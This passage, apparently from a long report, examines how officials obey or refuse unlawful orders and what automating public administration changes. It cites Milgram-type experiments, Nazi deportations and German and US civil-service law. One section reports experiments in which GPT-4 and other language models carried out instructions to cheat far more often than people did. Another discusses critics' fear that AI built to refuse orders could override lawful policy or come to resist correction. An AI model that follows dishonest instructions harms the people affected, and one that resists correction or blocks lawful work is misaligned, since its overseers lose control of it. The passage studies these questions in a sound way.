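A formally dressed experimenter first asked each student for the names of a few fellow students. He said he had recently kept six people in Rome in complete isolation, unable to see or hear. He said all of them had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had ignored two who asked him to stop. He wanted to repeat the experiment with students, although some scientists thought young brains were more sensitive to isolation. He asked the student to write an enthusiastic message persuading the people they had named to take part. The message had to include at least two words from a list such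 as "exciting" and "superb" and could not mention any negative effects.

The experimenter left the student alone for three minutes to think, and later for seven minutes at a computer. The second room had a mailbox and forms from a university research committee. A student who thought the research unethical could report it there anonymously.

Of the 149 students, 114 (76.5%) wrote the message and did not report the experimenter, 21 (14.1%) refused to write it, and 14 (9.4%) reported him. Nine of the 14 had also written the message. These nine partly did what Weber expected of officials, who object to an order and then carry it out, although they complained secretly to a committee rather than to the person in charge. If the experiment had been real, their complaints might have stopped it, but their messages could already have persuaded a friend to take part. At the housing agency, a confidential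 complaint would likewise not help patients whose payments stopped while a committee considered it.

The researchers described the situation to another 138 students and asked what they would do. Only 3.6% expected to obey, and 64.5% thought they would report the experimenter. An agency that surveys its staff on whether they would refuse an unlawful order may therefore get a reassuring but misleading result. The students who obeyed did not differ significantly from the others on six personality traits, or in how much weight they gave to other people's interests. The smallest group had only 14 people, so the study could have missed modest differences, but it does not support relying on hiring unusually principled people.

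### Belief in the cause

Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, dispute that these experiments are about obedience. They argue that people harm others on instruction because they identify with a cause and its leaders, and they call such people "engaged followers". On this view, Milgram's volunteers thought they were helping science, and they struggled because they also identified with the man receiving the shocks.

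In response to the experimenter's standard prompts, volunteers tended to go on when he said that the experiment required it, but typically refused when he said that they had no other choice. This is some evidence that they were not simply obeying orders, since the more forceful prompt should then have worked better. However, he used it only after milder ones had failed, so the volunteers who heard it were already the most resistant.

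Haslam and Reicher also report that obedience was higher in the variants where volunteers identified more with the experimenter, and that it fell when the study moved from Yale to commercial premises. After the experiment, one volunteer wrote that he was happy to have been "of service", but Milgram had just praised the volunteers for their contribution to science, which may have influenced what they wrote. Part of the evidence also came from analyses that Haslam and Reicher had not yet published. Later online experiments provide some further support. In the four studies of *Engaged followership and toxic science*, 61% of participants completed a harmful task, and their willingness to follow instructions depended partly on how they saw the cause they were advancing.

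Haslam and Reicher ran a prison study with the BBC in which they randomly assigned men to be guards or prisoners. Assigning the roles was not enough to make the men conform to them. The men acted as members of their group only if they identified with it, and the prisoners' shared identity at first helped them resist the guards.

Authority and belief in a cause can both explain obedience, because orders may work best on people who already accept the purpose. *Meta-Milgram* (lead author Nick Haslam) found that obedience also depended on how directive the experimenter was. A right to refuse might help if the housing agency's staff release the list because the manager is watching, but few of them would want to use it if they think that people who ignore letters are probably cheating.

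### Deportations on either side of a border

Laboratory studies last about an hour and involve strangers. In a working paper that is not peer-reviewed, Heldring studies offices that had existed for generations and examines whether more capable local governments were better or worse at carrying out the Nazi deportations. If the economists' optimistic reading of Weber is right, the more capable governments should have deported fewer people.

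The comparison depends on the former borders of Prussia, the state that unified Germany in 1871. Prussia began to reform its towns in 1808 and gave them broad powers to run their own affairs. In Bavaria, an edict of the same year barred municipalities from hiring staff without approval. Heldring finds that municipalities on the formerly Prussian side still had more specialised administrations in the twentieth century and collected more tax per person.

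The Gestapo, the secret police, ran the deportations, but local officials helped. In Leipzig in January 1942, the mayor met the head of the local police, the heads of the finance and labour offices and other officials before a transport. The city provided a school building with a gymnastics hall as a collection point. Municipal officials also checked the deportation list, adding names they thought were missing and removing people they believed had died. Historians still disagree about how important such help was across Germany.

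Heldring compared 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of the old border. After allowing for the size of the Jewish population in 1939 and other differences, such as support for the Nazi party, he found 36% more deportations on the Prussian side. The 36% comes from reading a result from a logarithmic model directly as a percentage, and the exact difference is closer to 45%. For an otherwise average municipality, the model predicts 126 people deported on the Prussian side and 88 on the other.

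The two sides could still have differed for reasons unrelated to local government. The Gestapo may have sent larger trains or more determined guards to formerly Prussian towns, for example. Heldring therefore reconstructed more than 400 transports and compared stops made by the same train, with the same route and staff, in formerly Prussian towns and in towns outside Prussia. He also adjusted for how many Jewish residents remained in each place and for the order of the stops, since a train has less room at later ones. He estimates that about 74% more people were deported from stops in formerly Prussian places. This sample includes Berlin. Without Berlin, the difference is similar to the one along the border.

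The Prussian difference appeared only in persecution that needed the help of municipal offices. To check whether greater hostility towards Jews on the Prussian side might explain it, Heldring used records of 744 anti-Semitic incidents before the Nazis took power in 1933, including beatings, public humiliations and attacks on shops. Party thugs committed most of them, without systematic help or opposition from local government. He found no difference in these incidents between the two sides. Near the border, the Nazi vote in 1933 was also almost the same.

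Heldring tested whether people had moved across the border in a way that could distort the comparison. He reports a p-value of 0.005 as evidence that they had not, but in the standard version of this test, such a low value would suggest that they had, so the result needs clarification. However, his separate migration figures show no difference between the two sides.

These results are strong evidence against the hope that a capable bureaucracy will protect people from a murderous government. They are much weaker evidence about refusal, because the formerly Prussian municipalities were better at many things, including supporting unemployed people, and their advantage in providing public services was similar before and after 1933. Heldring concludes that the government could use existing administrative skills for a new purpose. An office that kept addresses up to date for tax or welfare could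 also find people for deportation.

Capacity could therefore account for the whole difference even if officials in both places were equally willing to refuse. Suppose one in ten officials refuses in each of two towns, but only one town has an accurate register. That town will deport more people. The records show how many people were deported, but not how many officials objected, delayed or left a name off a list.

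Administrative knowledge could also help someone resist. Friedrich Lehmann, who headed the finance department in Frankfurt, on the Prussian side, had been an integral part of the city's Nazi administration. But he worked to get Jews removed from transports, and in 1944 he hid a Jewish woman, Erna Buttermilch, in his house. His case shows that a senior official in a capable administration could use his position against the policy, but it doesn't show how many others did so.

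### Hierarchy, tenure and small tasks

Heldring's most relevant result for Weber's readers is that the Prussian difference was concentrated in municipalities with more hierarchical administrations and a stronger bureaucratic culture. Capacity alone would not obviously explain this. The result also challenges the economists' idea that committed career officials will restrain a government, because the difference was larger where more staff had a status that partly rewarded commitment.

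But Heldring could not observe hierarchy or culture directly. He measured hierarchy by the ratio of white-collar to blue-collar workers, which does not show how many levels of command there were or how many people had to sign an order. A town with many clerks and few road workers scores high even if all the clerks report to one relaxed supervisor. More clerks can also maintain better lists, so an apparent effect of hierarchy may again be an effect of capacity.

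He measured bureaucratic culture by the share of white-collar staff who were *Beamte*, civil servants with tenure. Towns granted this status partly as a reward for commitment, but a high share may also reflect an experienced workforce. Tenure could make officials more likely to refuse, because it protects them from casual dismissal, or less likely, because it gives them more to lose. The share does not measure how officials discussed orders or what happened to those who objected.

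The old border does not solve this problem. It allows a comparison between similar places with different histories, but it did not determine which towns were more hierarchical. Those towns may also have differed in size, work or leadership. The Prussian difference was also concentrated where the Nazi vote was higher and where district administrators had organised deportations before the central order of 1941. Across Germany, it was larger in places with a history of anti-Semitism. Capable offices seem to have done the most harm where leaders or residents supported the policy, so ideology and capacity probably reinforced each other.

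Heldring also considers whether specialisation kept officials from facing the consequences of their work. He measured how evenly each municipality's staff were spread across 15 job categories and found more specialisation on the Prussian side. In Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?* (2022), an article about an earlier version of the paper, he suggested that dividing the work into small tasks made each step seem innocuous. The working paper cites laboratory research by Bartling and colleagues (2014) to support the idea that specialisation separates people from the overall results of their work. A laboratory experiment can isolate this effect, but specialisation in German town halls also made the work more efficient, so the deportation figures cannot show whether clerks felt less responsible or were simply faster.

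Heldring warns against applying the result everywhere. He told Kellogg Insight that strong legal frameworks and political competition can keep bureaucracies from carrying out harmful policies, and Germany had neither after 1933.

### Noticing, feeling responsible and being able to stop

The Utrecht studies give little support to the claim that procedure keeps officials from *noticing* harm, since most people in them saw that the orders were unfair and obeyed anyway. The claim may be more relevant when the harm is uncertain. In Milgram's experiment, the volunteers were told that the shocks were painful but not dangerous, and the psychologist Don Mixon thought many had believed this. He gave people different descriptions of the experiment and asked them to predict how others would behave. Nobody predicted full obedience when his description made the danger to the victim clear, but 90% did when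 he played the danger down.

Mixon measured predictions, which are often wrong, but his results suggest that what people know about the harm can matter a great deal. An official who sees only reference numbers is like a volunteer who trusts the experimenter's reassurance. The sociologist V. Lee Hamilton compared such volunteers to employees who make unsafe products because they cannot believe that their company would endanger its customers. Better information might lead some of them to object, but it would not be enough for people like the Utrecht participants, who already disapproved.

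The evidence that procedure keeps officials from *feeling responsible* is stronger, but mixed. People seem to obey more readily when someone else performs the harmful act, which fits Bauman's argument about distance. But according to a university press release on Neuroscience News, the participants who thought they were killing insects knew they were responsible and still complied. The Utrecht participants also obeyed an order they considered unfair, although people can consider an order unfair without accepting blame for obeying it. Dividing a task may well make harm easier to carry out, but asking one official to sign for it will not reliably produce a refusal.

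These studies have the most difficulty showing whether officials are *able to stop* the harm. A laboratory participant who refuses usually ends the session, but when an official refuses, another employee can release the list. Compliance fell when two people rebelled, which suggests that a visible refusal can spread and so have more effect than its immediate result. The German records also show that officials could sometimes change a list. Municipal labour offices occasionally had names removed from the transport lists to keep those people as forced labourers. However, the Gestapo typically set a quota for each transport, so someone else may have been taken in place of each person removed.

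Almost no experiments have tested whether routine itself makes people more obedient. The closest is in Grzyb and Dolinski's *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025). They noticed that Milgram's "teacher" only checked answers, which is a narrow and repetitive job. In their version, 36 of 40 people who only examined the learner pressed all ten switches, up to 150 volts. They expected people who had first taught the learner to obey less, and their results partly confirmed this. But teaching is not only less mechanical than checking answers; it also creates a relationship with the learner, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of routine either.

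Researchers could test this more directly by giving all the officials the same harmful list, with the same information about the hospital patients and the same instruction from a manager. Half would receive it as their first task, and the other half would receive it after releasing 40 harmless lists in the same format. The researchers would then compare how many people in each group refused.

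## How officials refuse, and what automation changes

If the official with the list of 3,000 tenants thinks an order is unlawful, her options depend on where she works. A German official has to object and may then have to obey. An American federal employee may decline the order, but takes a risk if she has misread the law. Officials in both countries also resist in ways that no statute provides for. Nearly all of these options depend on two conditions that automation can remove: somebody gives an order, and the work slows down if an official does not cooperate.

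### Objecting under German law

In Germany, the objection that Weber expected from officials is a legal duty. Under the Federal Civil Servants Act, officials bear full personal responsibility for the lawfulness of their official actions, but they must also carry out their superiors' orders. When these duties conflict, officials must object through a procedure called remonstration.

If the housing agency were a German federal office, the official would first have to raise her doubts without delay with the manager who gave her the list. If the manager insisted and she still had doubts, she would have to take them to the next superior, the director. If the director confirmed the order, she would have to release the list but would no longer be responsible for its lawfulness. She could require the director to confirm the order in writing.

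The director's confirmation does not bind her if the order violates human dignity, or if carrying it out would be a crime or a regulatory offence (a lesser breach, usually punishable by a fine) and she can recognise it as one. In those cases she remains responsible for what she does. If a superior demands immediate action because delay would be dangerous, and the higher superior cannot decide in time, she must carry out the order within the same limits and can ask for written confirmation straight afterwards. State and municipal officials follow almost identical steps under a separate Act.

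Officials must check whether each act is lawful before they perform it, according to *Aspekte zu Dienstpflichten von Beamten* (2021), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. How thorough the check must be depends on the official's post, training and experience, and neglecting it can lead to disciplinary action. Officials should also mention doubts about whether a measure makes sense, as part of their duty to advise. But remonstration concerns lawfulness, so it offers little help against a cruel deadline that is legally valid.

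Remonstration therefore ends with the official releasing the list, unless suspending the hospital patients is an offence or an attack on their dignity. It still makes two superiors consider the patients, and one of them may have to sign. A director who has to sign might reconsider. But if Milgram was right that people obey more easily once they hold the person in charge responsible, the signature could also make it easier for the official to release the next list.

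### Declining an order in the United States

American federal employees do not have to obey an unlawful order, even after a superior confirms it. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 prohibits agencies from retaliating against employees who refuse an order because obeying it would break a law. *Senate Report 115-30* calls this the "right-to-disobey" provision.

For a time, "law" in this provision did not include regulations. Timothy Rainey, who oversaw a contractor's work for a federal agency, refused an order because he thought obeying it would mean interfering with the contractor's staffing, in violation of federal purchasing regulations. The agency took away his oversight duties. In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the Federal Circuit held that the provision covered orders to violate a statute but not a regulation. Congress reversed this in 2017 with the Follow the Rules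 Act, as Zuckerman Law explains in *Does Whistleblower Law Protects Refusal to Obey Unlawful Order?* The bill, as reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives committee report, inserted "rule, or regulation" after "law". The change matters in benefits offices, where regulations often set the details of deadlines and notices.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, treats refusing an order and reporting it as separate rights. An employee who discloses wrongdoing needs only a reasonable belief that the information shows a violation, gross mismanagement or a gross waste of funds. The clause on refusal instead covers an order that "would require" a violation, so its wording seems to make reporting an order safer than refusing it for an employee who is mistaken about the law. In either case, once the employee makes out a claim of retaliation, the agency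 must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway, as the Board explained in *Arthur Fisher v. Department of the Interior*.

German officials can also report outside the chain of command. Their duty of confidentiality does not prevent them from reporting a well-founded suspicion of corruption to prosecutors, or from passing on information to a reporting office under the country's whistleblower law. But a report only helps if someone acts on it, and internal warnings did not stop Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, from starting.

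The American protections also depend on who enforces them, and this changed in 2026. In February, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, finalised a category called Schedule Policy/Career for staff in "policy-influencing" posts. Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026) gives an estimate of 50,000 such staff. They can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Board. Their own agencies, rather than the independent Office of Special Counsel, now investigate their claims of retaliation for whistleblowing. A National Law Review commentary, *Perspective- The Fox is Now Guarding the Hen House* (2026), objects that the official who decides such a claim may report to the head of the accused agency. OPM says that the rule protects whistleblowers and that staff can still go to court over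 retaliation.

President Trump moved nearly 8,000 posts into the new category in June (Bogardus, 2026, *Trump strips civil service protections from thousands of workers*). At the end of July, OPM finalised rules that shift several types of appeal from the Board to OPM (Wagner, 2026, *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals*). An official who decides what the software should do about unanswered letters might well hold a policy-influencing post, though one who only releases lists probably does not.

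### Delay, leniency and resignation

Researchers usually describe how people respond to an organisation that disappoints them in terms taken from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that people can leave (*exit*) or try to change the organisation from within (*voice*), and that loyalty inclines them to stay and speak up. Remonstration and whistleblowing are forms of voice. Exit works less well against a government than against a shop, because officials who resign still live with the government's policies. Hirschman also discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to accept them as dissenters, and could predict and discount their objections.

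If the official at the housing agency resigned, she would not have to release the list, but her successor probably would. The agency would also lose the person most likely to object next time. A public resignation might do more, since outsiders would at least learn about the patients.

Officials can also stay in their jobs and resist secretly. Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, calls this *guerrilla government* in *The Ethics of Dissent* (2006). She uses the term for actions by career officials who work against their superiors' wishes and, for strategic reasons, usually avoid going public. In one of her cases, wildlife employees in Nevada worked quietly with environmental groups to obtain water for wetlands that were drying out. O'Leary does not assume that such officials are right. Some see a danger before anyone else, and others are wrong or serve themselves.

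At the housing agency, the official could mislay the list for a fortnight, count a neighbour's phone call as a tenant's reply, or tip off a hospital social worker. This could help some patients the same day, which a formal complaint rarely does, but only those she happened to know about. The order would stay in force for everyone else. It would also leave no honest record, so the minister would never learn that the deadline was harming people, and nobody could check whether she was favouring tenants she liked.

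### The democratic objection

Secret resistance is the easiest kind to attack on democratic grounds, because an unelected official blocks the lawful policy of an elected government. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, defended the new category in these terms, saying that no organisation can function if its staff will not carry out the administration's "lawful objectives and orders". According to the National Law Review's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees*, the rule's stated aim is to let agencies quickly remove staff who perform poorly, engage in misconduct or obstruct the democratic process by subverting presidential directives.

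Kupor also claimed there were many clear examples of employees who "resist or slow-walk" the president's policies. FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* noted that he offered no evidence for his related suggestion that some career officials pursue their own policies. Max Stier, head of the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, replied that the government could use the category to replace experts with supporters who do the president's bidding.

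The objection is serious, but it applies more to some kinds of refusal than others. An official who openly declines to break a law is defending what an elected legislature passed, and a court can decide whether she read the law correctly. Kupor's complaint concerned lawful orders. The objection is strongest against an official who secretly delays a valid policy because she dislikes it, since she takes a decision that belongs to elected politicians and hides it from them. Her delay may help the patients, but a colleague could use the same method to delay a law extending the allowance to refugees.

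### Fewer people to refuse

Automation reduces the number of people whose cooperation a policy needs. Suppose thirty officials each handle 100 of the 3,000 tenants, and each has a one-in-ten chance of refusing, independently of the others. On average, three officials will refuse and 300 tenants will keep their allowance. The chance that at least one official refuses is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

If the agency instead gives the whole list to one official with the same one-in-ten chance of refusing, the average number of tenants protected is still 300, but there is a 90% chance that the official complies and all 3,000 lose their money. Using thirty officials protects no more tenants on average, but it makes it almost certain that a manager will hear an objection. In the Utrecht experiments, compliance fell when two fellow participants rebelled, which suggests that the first objection may also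 prompt others. In a real office, the chance that at least one of the thirty refuses would be lower than 96%, because officials who share a manager and a training course tend to make the same choice.

If the software releases the list automatically, no official is left to refuse. New Zealand's automated reviews of two benefits for caregivers already suspend payment when no reply arrives by the deadline. In a system like this, no official receives an order about a particular tenant that they could object to when the money stops. The only order was the earlier one to build or run the system.

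That instruction went to designers. As Bovens and Zouridis argued, discretion moves to them when software starts to decide cases. A designer who refused to program the ten-day rule could protect every patient at once, which no official at a counter can do. But designers work before any particular tenant is in hospital, so they have to imagine the harm. They may also work for a supplier. The German duty to remonstrate and the American right to disobey apply to the government's own staff, so a supplier's programmers would have to rely on any other legal protection they have.

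Software can also make quiet resistance harder for the officials who remain, because it can record when an official opened the list and how she classified each reply. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a government could use the surveillance that AI makes possible to enforce conformity among its own staff. They suggest that authorities test in advance whether a new government or an invader hostile to the population could quickly turn a system against constitutional aims. Heldring's evidence from Germany, where better-organised towns deported more people, is another reason for this concern.

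### One disposition in place of many

Replacing thirty officials with one program also removes the differences between them. The political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who worked as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency, studied these differences in *When the State Meets the Street* (2017). Some officials he describes are indifferent and just process cases, some see themselves as caregivers, and some see themselves as enforcers who protect the programme from cheats. Zacka thinks each attitude goes wrong when taken to the extreme, but that an office containing all three can correct itself. Faced with the list, a caregiver might look up who is in hospital, an enforcer might insist that the agency still stop paying people who are ignoring it, and they would have to argue about what to do.

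Michael Lipsky defended officials' discretion partly on the practical ground that no rulebook covers every case. Better software might weaken that argument by handling more cases. Schmitz and Bryson point out that it does not weaken Zacka's argument for variety, because variety disappears when one capable system handles everything. In a related argument in 2023, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh compared AI systems with Zacka's indifferent official and warned that many systems with the same disposition would destroy the variety an office depends on.

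Schmitz and Bryson agree about the danger but object to picturing the software as a row of identical clerks. They also doubt that it would be neutral, since it may favour its supplier's interests. In their view, variety survives only if the authority keeps enough staff with different outlooks and real autonomy. An office with few staff could lose much of its ability to resist an extreme policy, including one a government adopted legitimately.

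In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore extends this argument from individual offices to the constitutional system. He argues that liberal democracies depend on officials who object, judges who block orders and administrators who demand reasons, because this friction slows hasty or tyrannical uses of power. He uses "algocracy" for government in which software supports institutions that are still genuinely human, and "algoarchy" for government in which those points of resistance have disappeared.

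Livermore does not think a human in the loop is enough to prevent this. People who sit alone in cubicles and click "approve" have only formal control, because they have no colleagues to argue with and no forum for contesting a policy. This helps explain why a reviewer may be able to override a single output but not refuse a programme. The reviewer needed access to the payroll record to correct Joan Pell's income. An official who wants to contest the list of 3,000 names also needs other people who will listen.

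He says less about where friction does more good than harm. He accepts that using software to choose public contracts may be defensible in Albania, where corruption is a recognised problem, although even there an official's choice of contractor can bring a new community into political life. Friction also protects bad practices. The Dutch student grants officials who held sewing against a girl would have created friction if a minister had told them to stop.

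Automation can also make harm easier to notice. In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021), Matthew Young and colleagues treat administrative evil partly as an information problem, in which people at one level of an organisation do not know what those at another are doing. They argue that AI could increase or reduce the risk, depending on how public bodies use it. A program that matched the 3,000 names against hospital records, where the law allowed this, could show the director the patients whom a chain of four employees had hidden from him. He might still decide to stop their money.

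### Giving a machine a dishonest instruction

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compares people and machines directly. It reports 13 experiments on people who could profit from cheating. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants, according to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research.

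In the basic task, participants privately saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent for each point they reported, so an honest person could expect 35 cents and someone who always reported a six earned 60. When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. Other participants had to give the job to a machine, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

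| How participants instructed the machine | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each result of the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The pattern was almost the same in a second experiment, in which participants could choose whether to use the machine. People apparently found it easier to cheat when they did not have to spell out how. A director might hesitate to write "stop the allowance of tenants in hospital", but could ask a system to reduce spending on inactive claims without mentioning the patients.

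The researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human and for a machine. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and earned a bonus for doing what the writer intended. The first machine agent was GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The people and GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the instruction was to cheat as much as possible, the people complied in 42% of cases and GPT-4 in 93%. In a similar experiment about declaring income, where the tax went to the Red Cross, the people complied in 26% of cases and GPT-4 in 61%.

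The difference remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent instructions meant for the other, so the wording of the instructions did not explain it. The researchers also tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the die task, Llama complied with 79% of the fully dishonest instructions, while the other models, including GPT-4 on a repeat test, complied with 98%.

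Warnings helped, but general ones helped least reliably. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting the die and was added to the end of each user's instruction. A general reminder about fairness and integrity would be much easier for an agency to install once and leave in place. At the housing agency, an equally specific ban would have to mention tenants in hospital, so somebody would have to know about the problem before writing the ban.

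These results do not show that officials would refuse more than half of all unlawful orders. The human agents were strangers doing a small online task, and their "superior" was another participant who could not harm their careers. At Utrecht, where an experimenter gave the orders, nearly everyone obeyed. The machines' results are also out of date, because developers have replaced all four models. But GPT-4, the oldest, responded best to the warnings, so newer models are not necessarily better at refusing. An authority that wants to know how its current model behaves would have to test it with the kinds of instruction its own staff might give.

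### Should the software refuse?

If machines carry out orders that some people would refuse, developers could try to build refusal into the machines. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in government should be designed to refuse illegal actions, even when instructed to take them. Otherwise, officials who want to break the law could rely on software where they once needed willing subordinates.

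Some developers have published policies along these lines. In the constitution for its Claude models (January 2026), Anthropic compares the model to the many people whose cooperation an illegitimate seizure of power has usually required, and asks it to refuse such help even to Anthropic. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, bars its models from illegal activity and rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance. These documents state the companies' intentions, and only tests can show whether the models behave that way. An ordinary benefits order may also be harder to judge than a coup, because whether the agency may suspend benefits for a patient who has not answered a letter depends on regulations, case law and facts that may not be in the file.

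Critics object that such refusals weaken human control. A supplier that decides when its model refuses can obstruct an elected government's lawful policy, and voters have even less control over a private company than over a civil servant. A model that misreads the law could also stop payments or hold up suspensions in every office that uses it, whereas an official who makes the same mistake delays one list. And a system that resists instructions might one day resist correction as well. Anthropic's constitution tries to separate refusal from resistance to correction by allowing the model to object openly and decline to take part, while asking it not to deceive or sabotage the people who legitimately oversee it.

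The opposite weakness may matter more in a hostile government. Schmitz and Bryson argue that only people can bear responsibility in a bureaucracy, because they care about punishment and cannot simply stop caring. Developers can change a digital system's responses at any time. A government that disliked a model's refusals could therefore ask the supplier to remove them, or buy another model. Officials might also start to treat the absence of a refusal as legal clearance. The official with the list, for example, could tell herself that the system would have refused if anything were wrong.

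A more modest design would copy remonstration. When the software detected a possible breach of the law, it would stop, show the reason for stopping, and send the matter to a named official, who would have to confirm the order in writing before it went ahead. People would keep the decision and the responsibility for it. But this would protect the patients only if the official was willing to refuse, and false alarms would delay payments to other people.

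### Whether automation must hide responsibility

Schmitz and Bryson argue that responsibility does not have to disappear when AI enters a bureaucracy. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement that hides a gap in responsibility by treating something unsuitable, such as a computer program, as the responsible party. In their view, ethics sinks result from technical and organisational decisions, so authorities can avoid them and are negligent if they do not.

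The first of their three conditions is that a clear line of accountability must lead from every outcome to a person. That person must have discretion as well as something at stake. Without discretion, the authority creates what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*, in which someone takes the blame for a system they could not control. The official with forty claims to finish before lunch would be in this position if the agency disciplined her for approving Pell's rejection.

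The second condition is that people can check whether the system works correctly. Schmitz and Bryson think people can do this without understanding every internal calculation. If a program highlights where two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it is right. Their argument is convincing for tasks with an answer that someone can look up. It is harder to apply to a risk score, because nobody can verify a single prediction of misreporting by reading the file. The authority would have to compare many scores with later findings.

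Finally, an authority should introduce AI only where it damages neither the faithful execution of laws nor *stewardship*, the civil service's task of keeping the state able to serve the public in the long run. The two can conflict, because an office that carries out every new law immediately is less able to slow down a reckless one. Schmitz and Bryson expect that authorities will seldom have to choose between them, because most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve at one without getting worse at the other.

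Their case is conceptual, and they do not test it on working agencies. They do show that "the computer decided" is a poor excuse, because someone chose a system that keeps no records or has no one who answers for it. It is less certain that their conditions would lead to more refusals, since the participants in the insect experiment complied even though they knew they were responsible. An agency could name the person accountable for the ten-day rule and give her full information about the patients, and she might still release the list.

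## How AI errors differ from clerical errors

An official can override a wrong decision only after noticing the mistake, and some mistakes are much easier to notice than others. A *clerical error* is a mistake a human official makes in handling a case, such as misreading a form, mistyping a figure or misapplying a rule. Officials make many of these errors, so anyone judging an automated system should first find out how well the office did without it.

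### How often officials get it wrong

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, decides asylum claims and scores a sample of its own decisions. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the country's independent inspector of borders and immigration, examined the scores for 3,040 decisions from the year to October 2025. Reviewers rated 54% of the decisions satisfactory. They found significant or worse errors in another 40% but thought the outcome was right. The other 6% received the lowest score, which means the outcome was probably wrong or a serious error involved a special policy such as safeguarding.

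These percentages are unreliable. The Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory in the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. The reviewers' work was also poor. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the specialists who review decisions, but several offices did not, and where they did, only 38% of the results were satisfactory. In a separate exercise, a casework team reviewed 47 grants of asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision. Tuckett thinks those grants were probably incorrect, though a person with little evidence on file may still be a refugee.

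Officials also disagree with one another. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, compared how American adjudicators decided similar asylum claims. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. The law leaves judges some discretion, so not every difference is an error, but a gap this wide means the outcome depended heavily on which judge an applicant got.

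*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites a 2011 analysis which found that rulings on American disability benefits also differ markedly from one official to another. The paper lists common causes of human error, including fatigue, limited memory and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. Coglianese and Lai think these weaknesses make a strong case for automation, but add that an agency should compare a particular tool with the people who now do the same task.

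### Food-stamp errors and the software to find them

The United States measures errors every year in its food-stamp programme, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). The states together re-examine about 50,000 household files, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) reviews about half of these, according to Fox 5 NY's *USDA*. In June, USDA (2026) announced a national payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, or $10.1 billion. Congress has set a threshold of 6%.

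The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of the money paid, so it does not mean that officials got one household in ten wrong. It excludes miscalculations up to a limit, which was $57 in 2025, and the underpayment figure leaves out people whom a state wrongly turned away, according to *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, an online dashboard of SNAP data.

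The rate also combines mistakes by agencies with mistakes by claimants. A caseworker may enter the wrong rent, or a family may forget to report a pay rise. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, emphasizes outdated technology and too few staff at state agencies. Chronis reports in *Illinois SNAP errors could cost taxpayers hundreds of millions* that a USDA deputy secretary likewise blamed the state for nearly $660 million of errors in Illinois. But Indiana has added alerts for income changes that households did not report, so some errors do begin with the claimant. Because states already use software to work out eligibility, the 10.62% isn't purely a measure of human error.

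A 2025 law gives states a financial reason to reduce their error rates. Most states at or above the 6% threshold will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of the cost of benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI that analyses cases and flags possible errors. In November 2026 the radio programme Marketplace described states as spending millions of dollars on "untested" systems of this kind. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reported advocates' warnings that there was little evidence of safeguards. In a more cautious pilot described by GovExec (2026), caseworkers ask an AI program about policy, receive an answer with sources, and decide eligibility themselves.

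Florida's legislature set aside $4 million in 2026 for a contractor to find and correct wrong decisions with machine learning. The agency signed the contract on 11 September, after the state's average error rate had risen from 14.49% through March to 14.61% through May. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) cites this increase as an apparent sign that the effort had the opposite effect, but the increase happened before the contractor started, so it doesn't show whether the tool works.

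Indiana's SNAP payment error rate fell from 9.77% to a preliminary 6.06% after the state funded 65 posts for a team that reviews extra cases before payment, according to the Cato Institute's *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*. Arizona's rate fell from 10.80% to a preliminary 6.48% after the state began continuously comparing claimants' income with employers' wage data. The Cato Institute is a think tank that supports the new penalties. Both states changed several things at once, so it is hard to credit any one measure.

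The error rate may also fall while the service gets worse. Suppose a new tool flags every family whose rent has changed, and the state demands three more documents from each. Some eligible families will give up. The state will pay out less money in error, and the families who gave up will not raise the rate because it excludes wrongful denials.

### Four kinds of error

The errors in Pell's housing claim differ in their causes and in how many other people they affect. They looked alike from the outside because any of them could have led to a rejection letter.

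| | Clerical error | Rule-based software | Statistical model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
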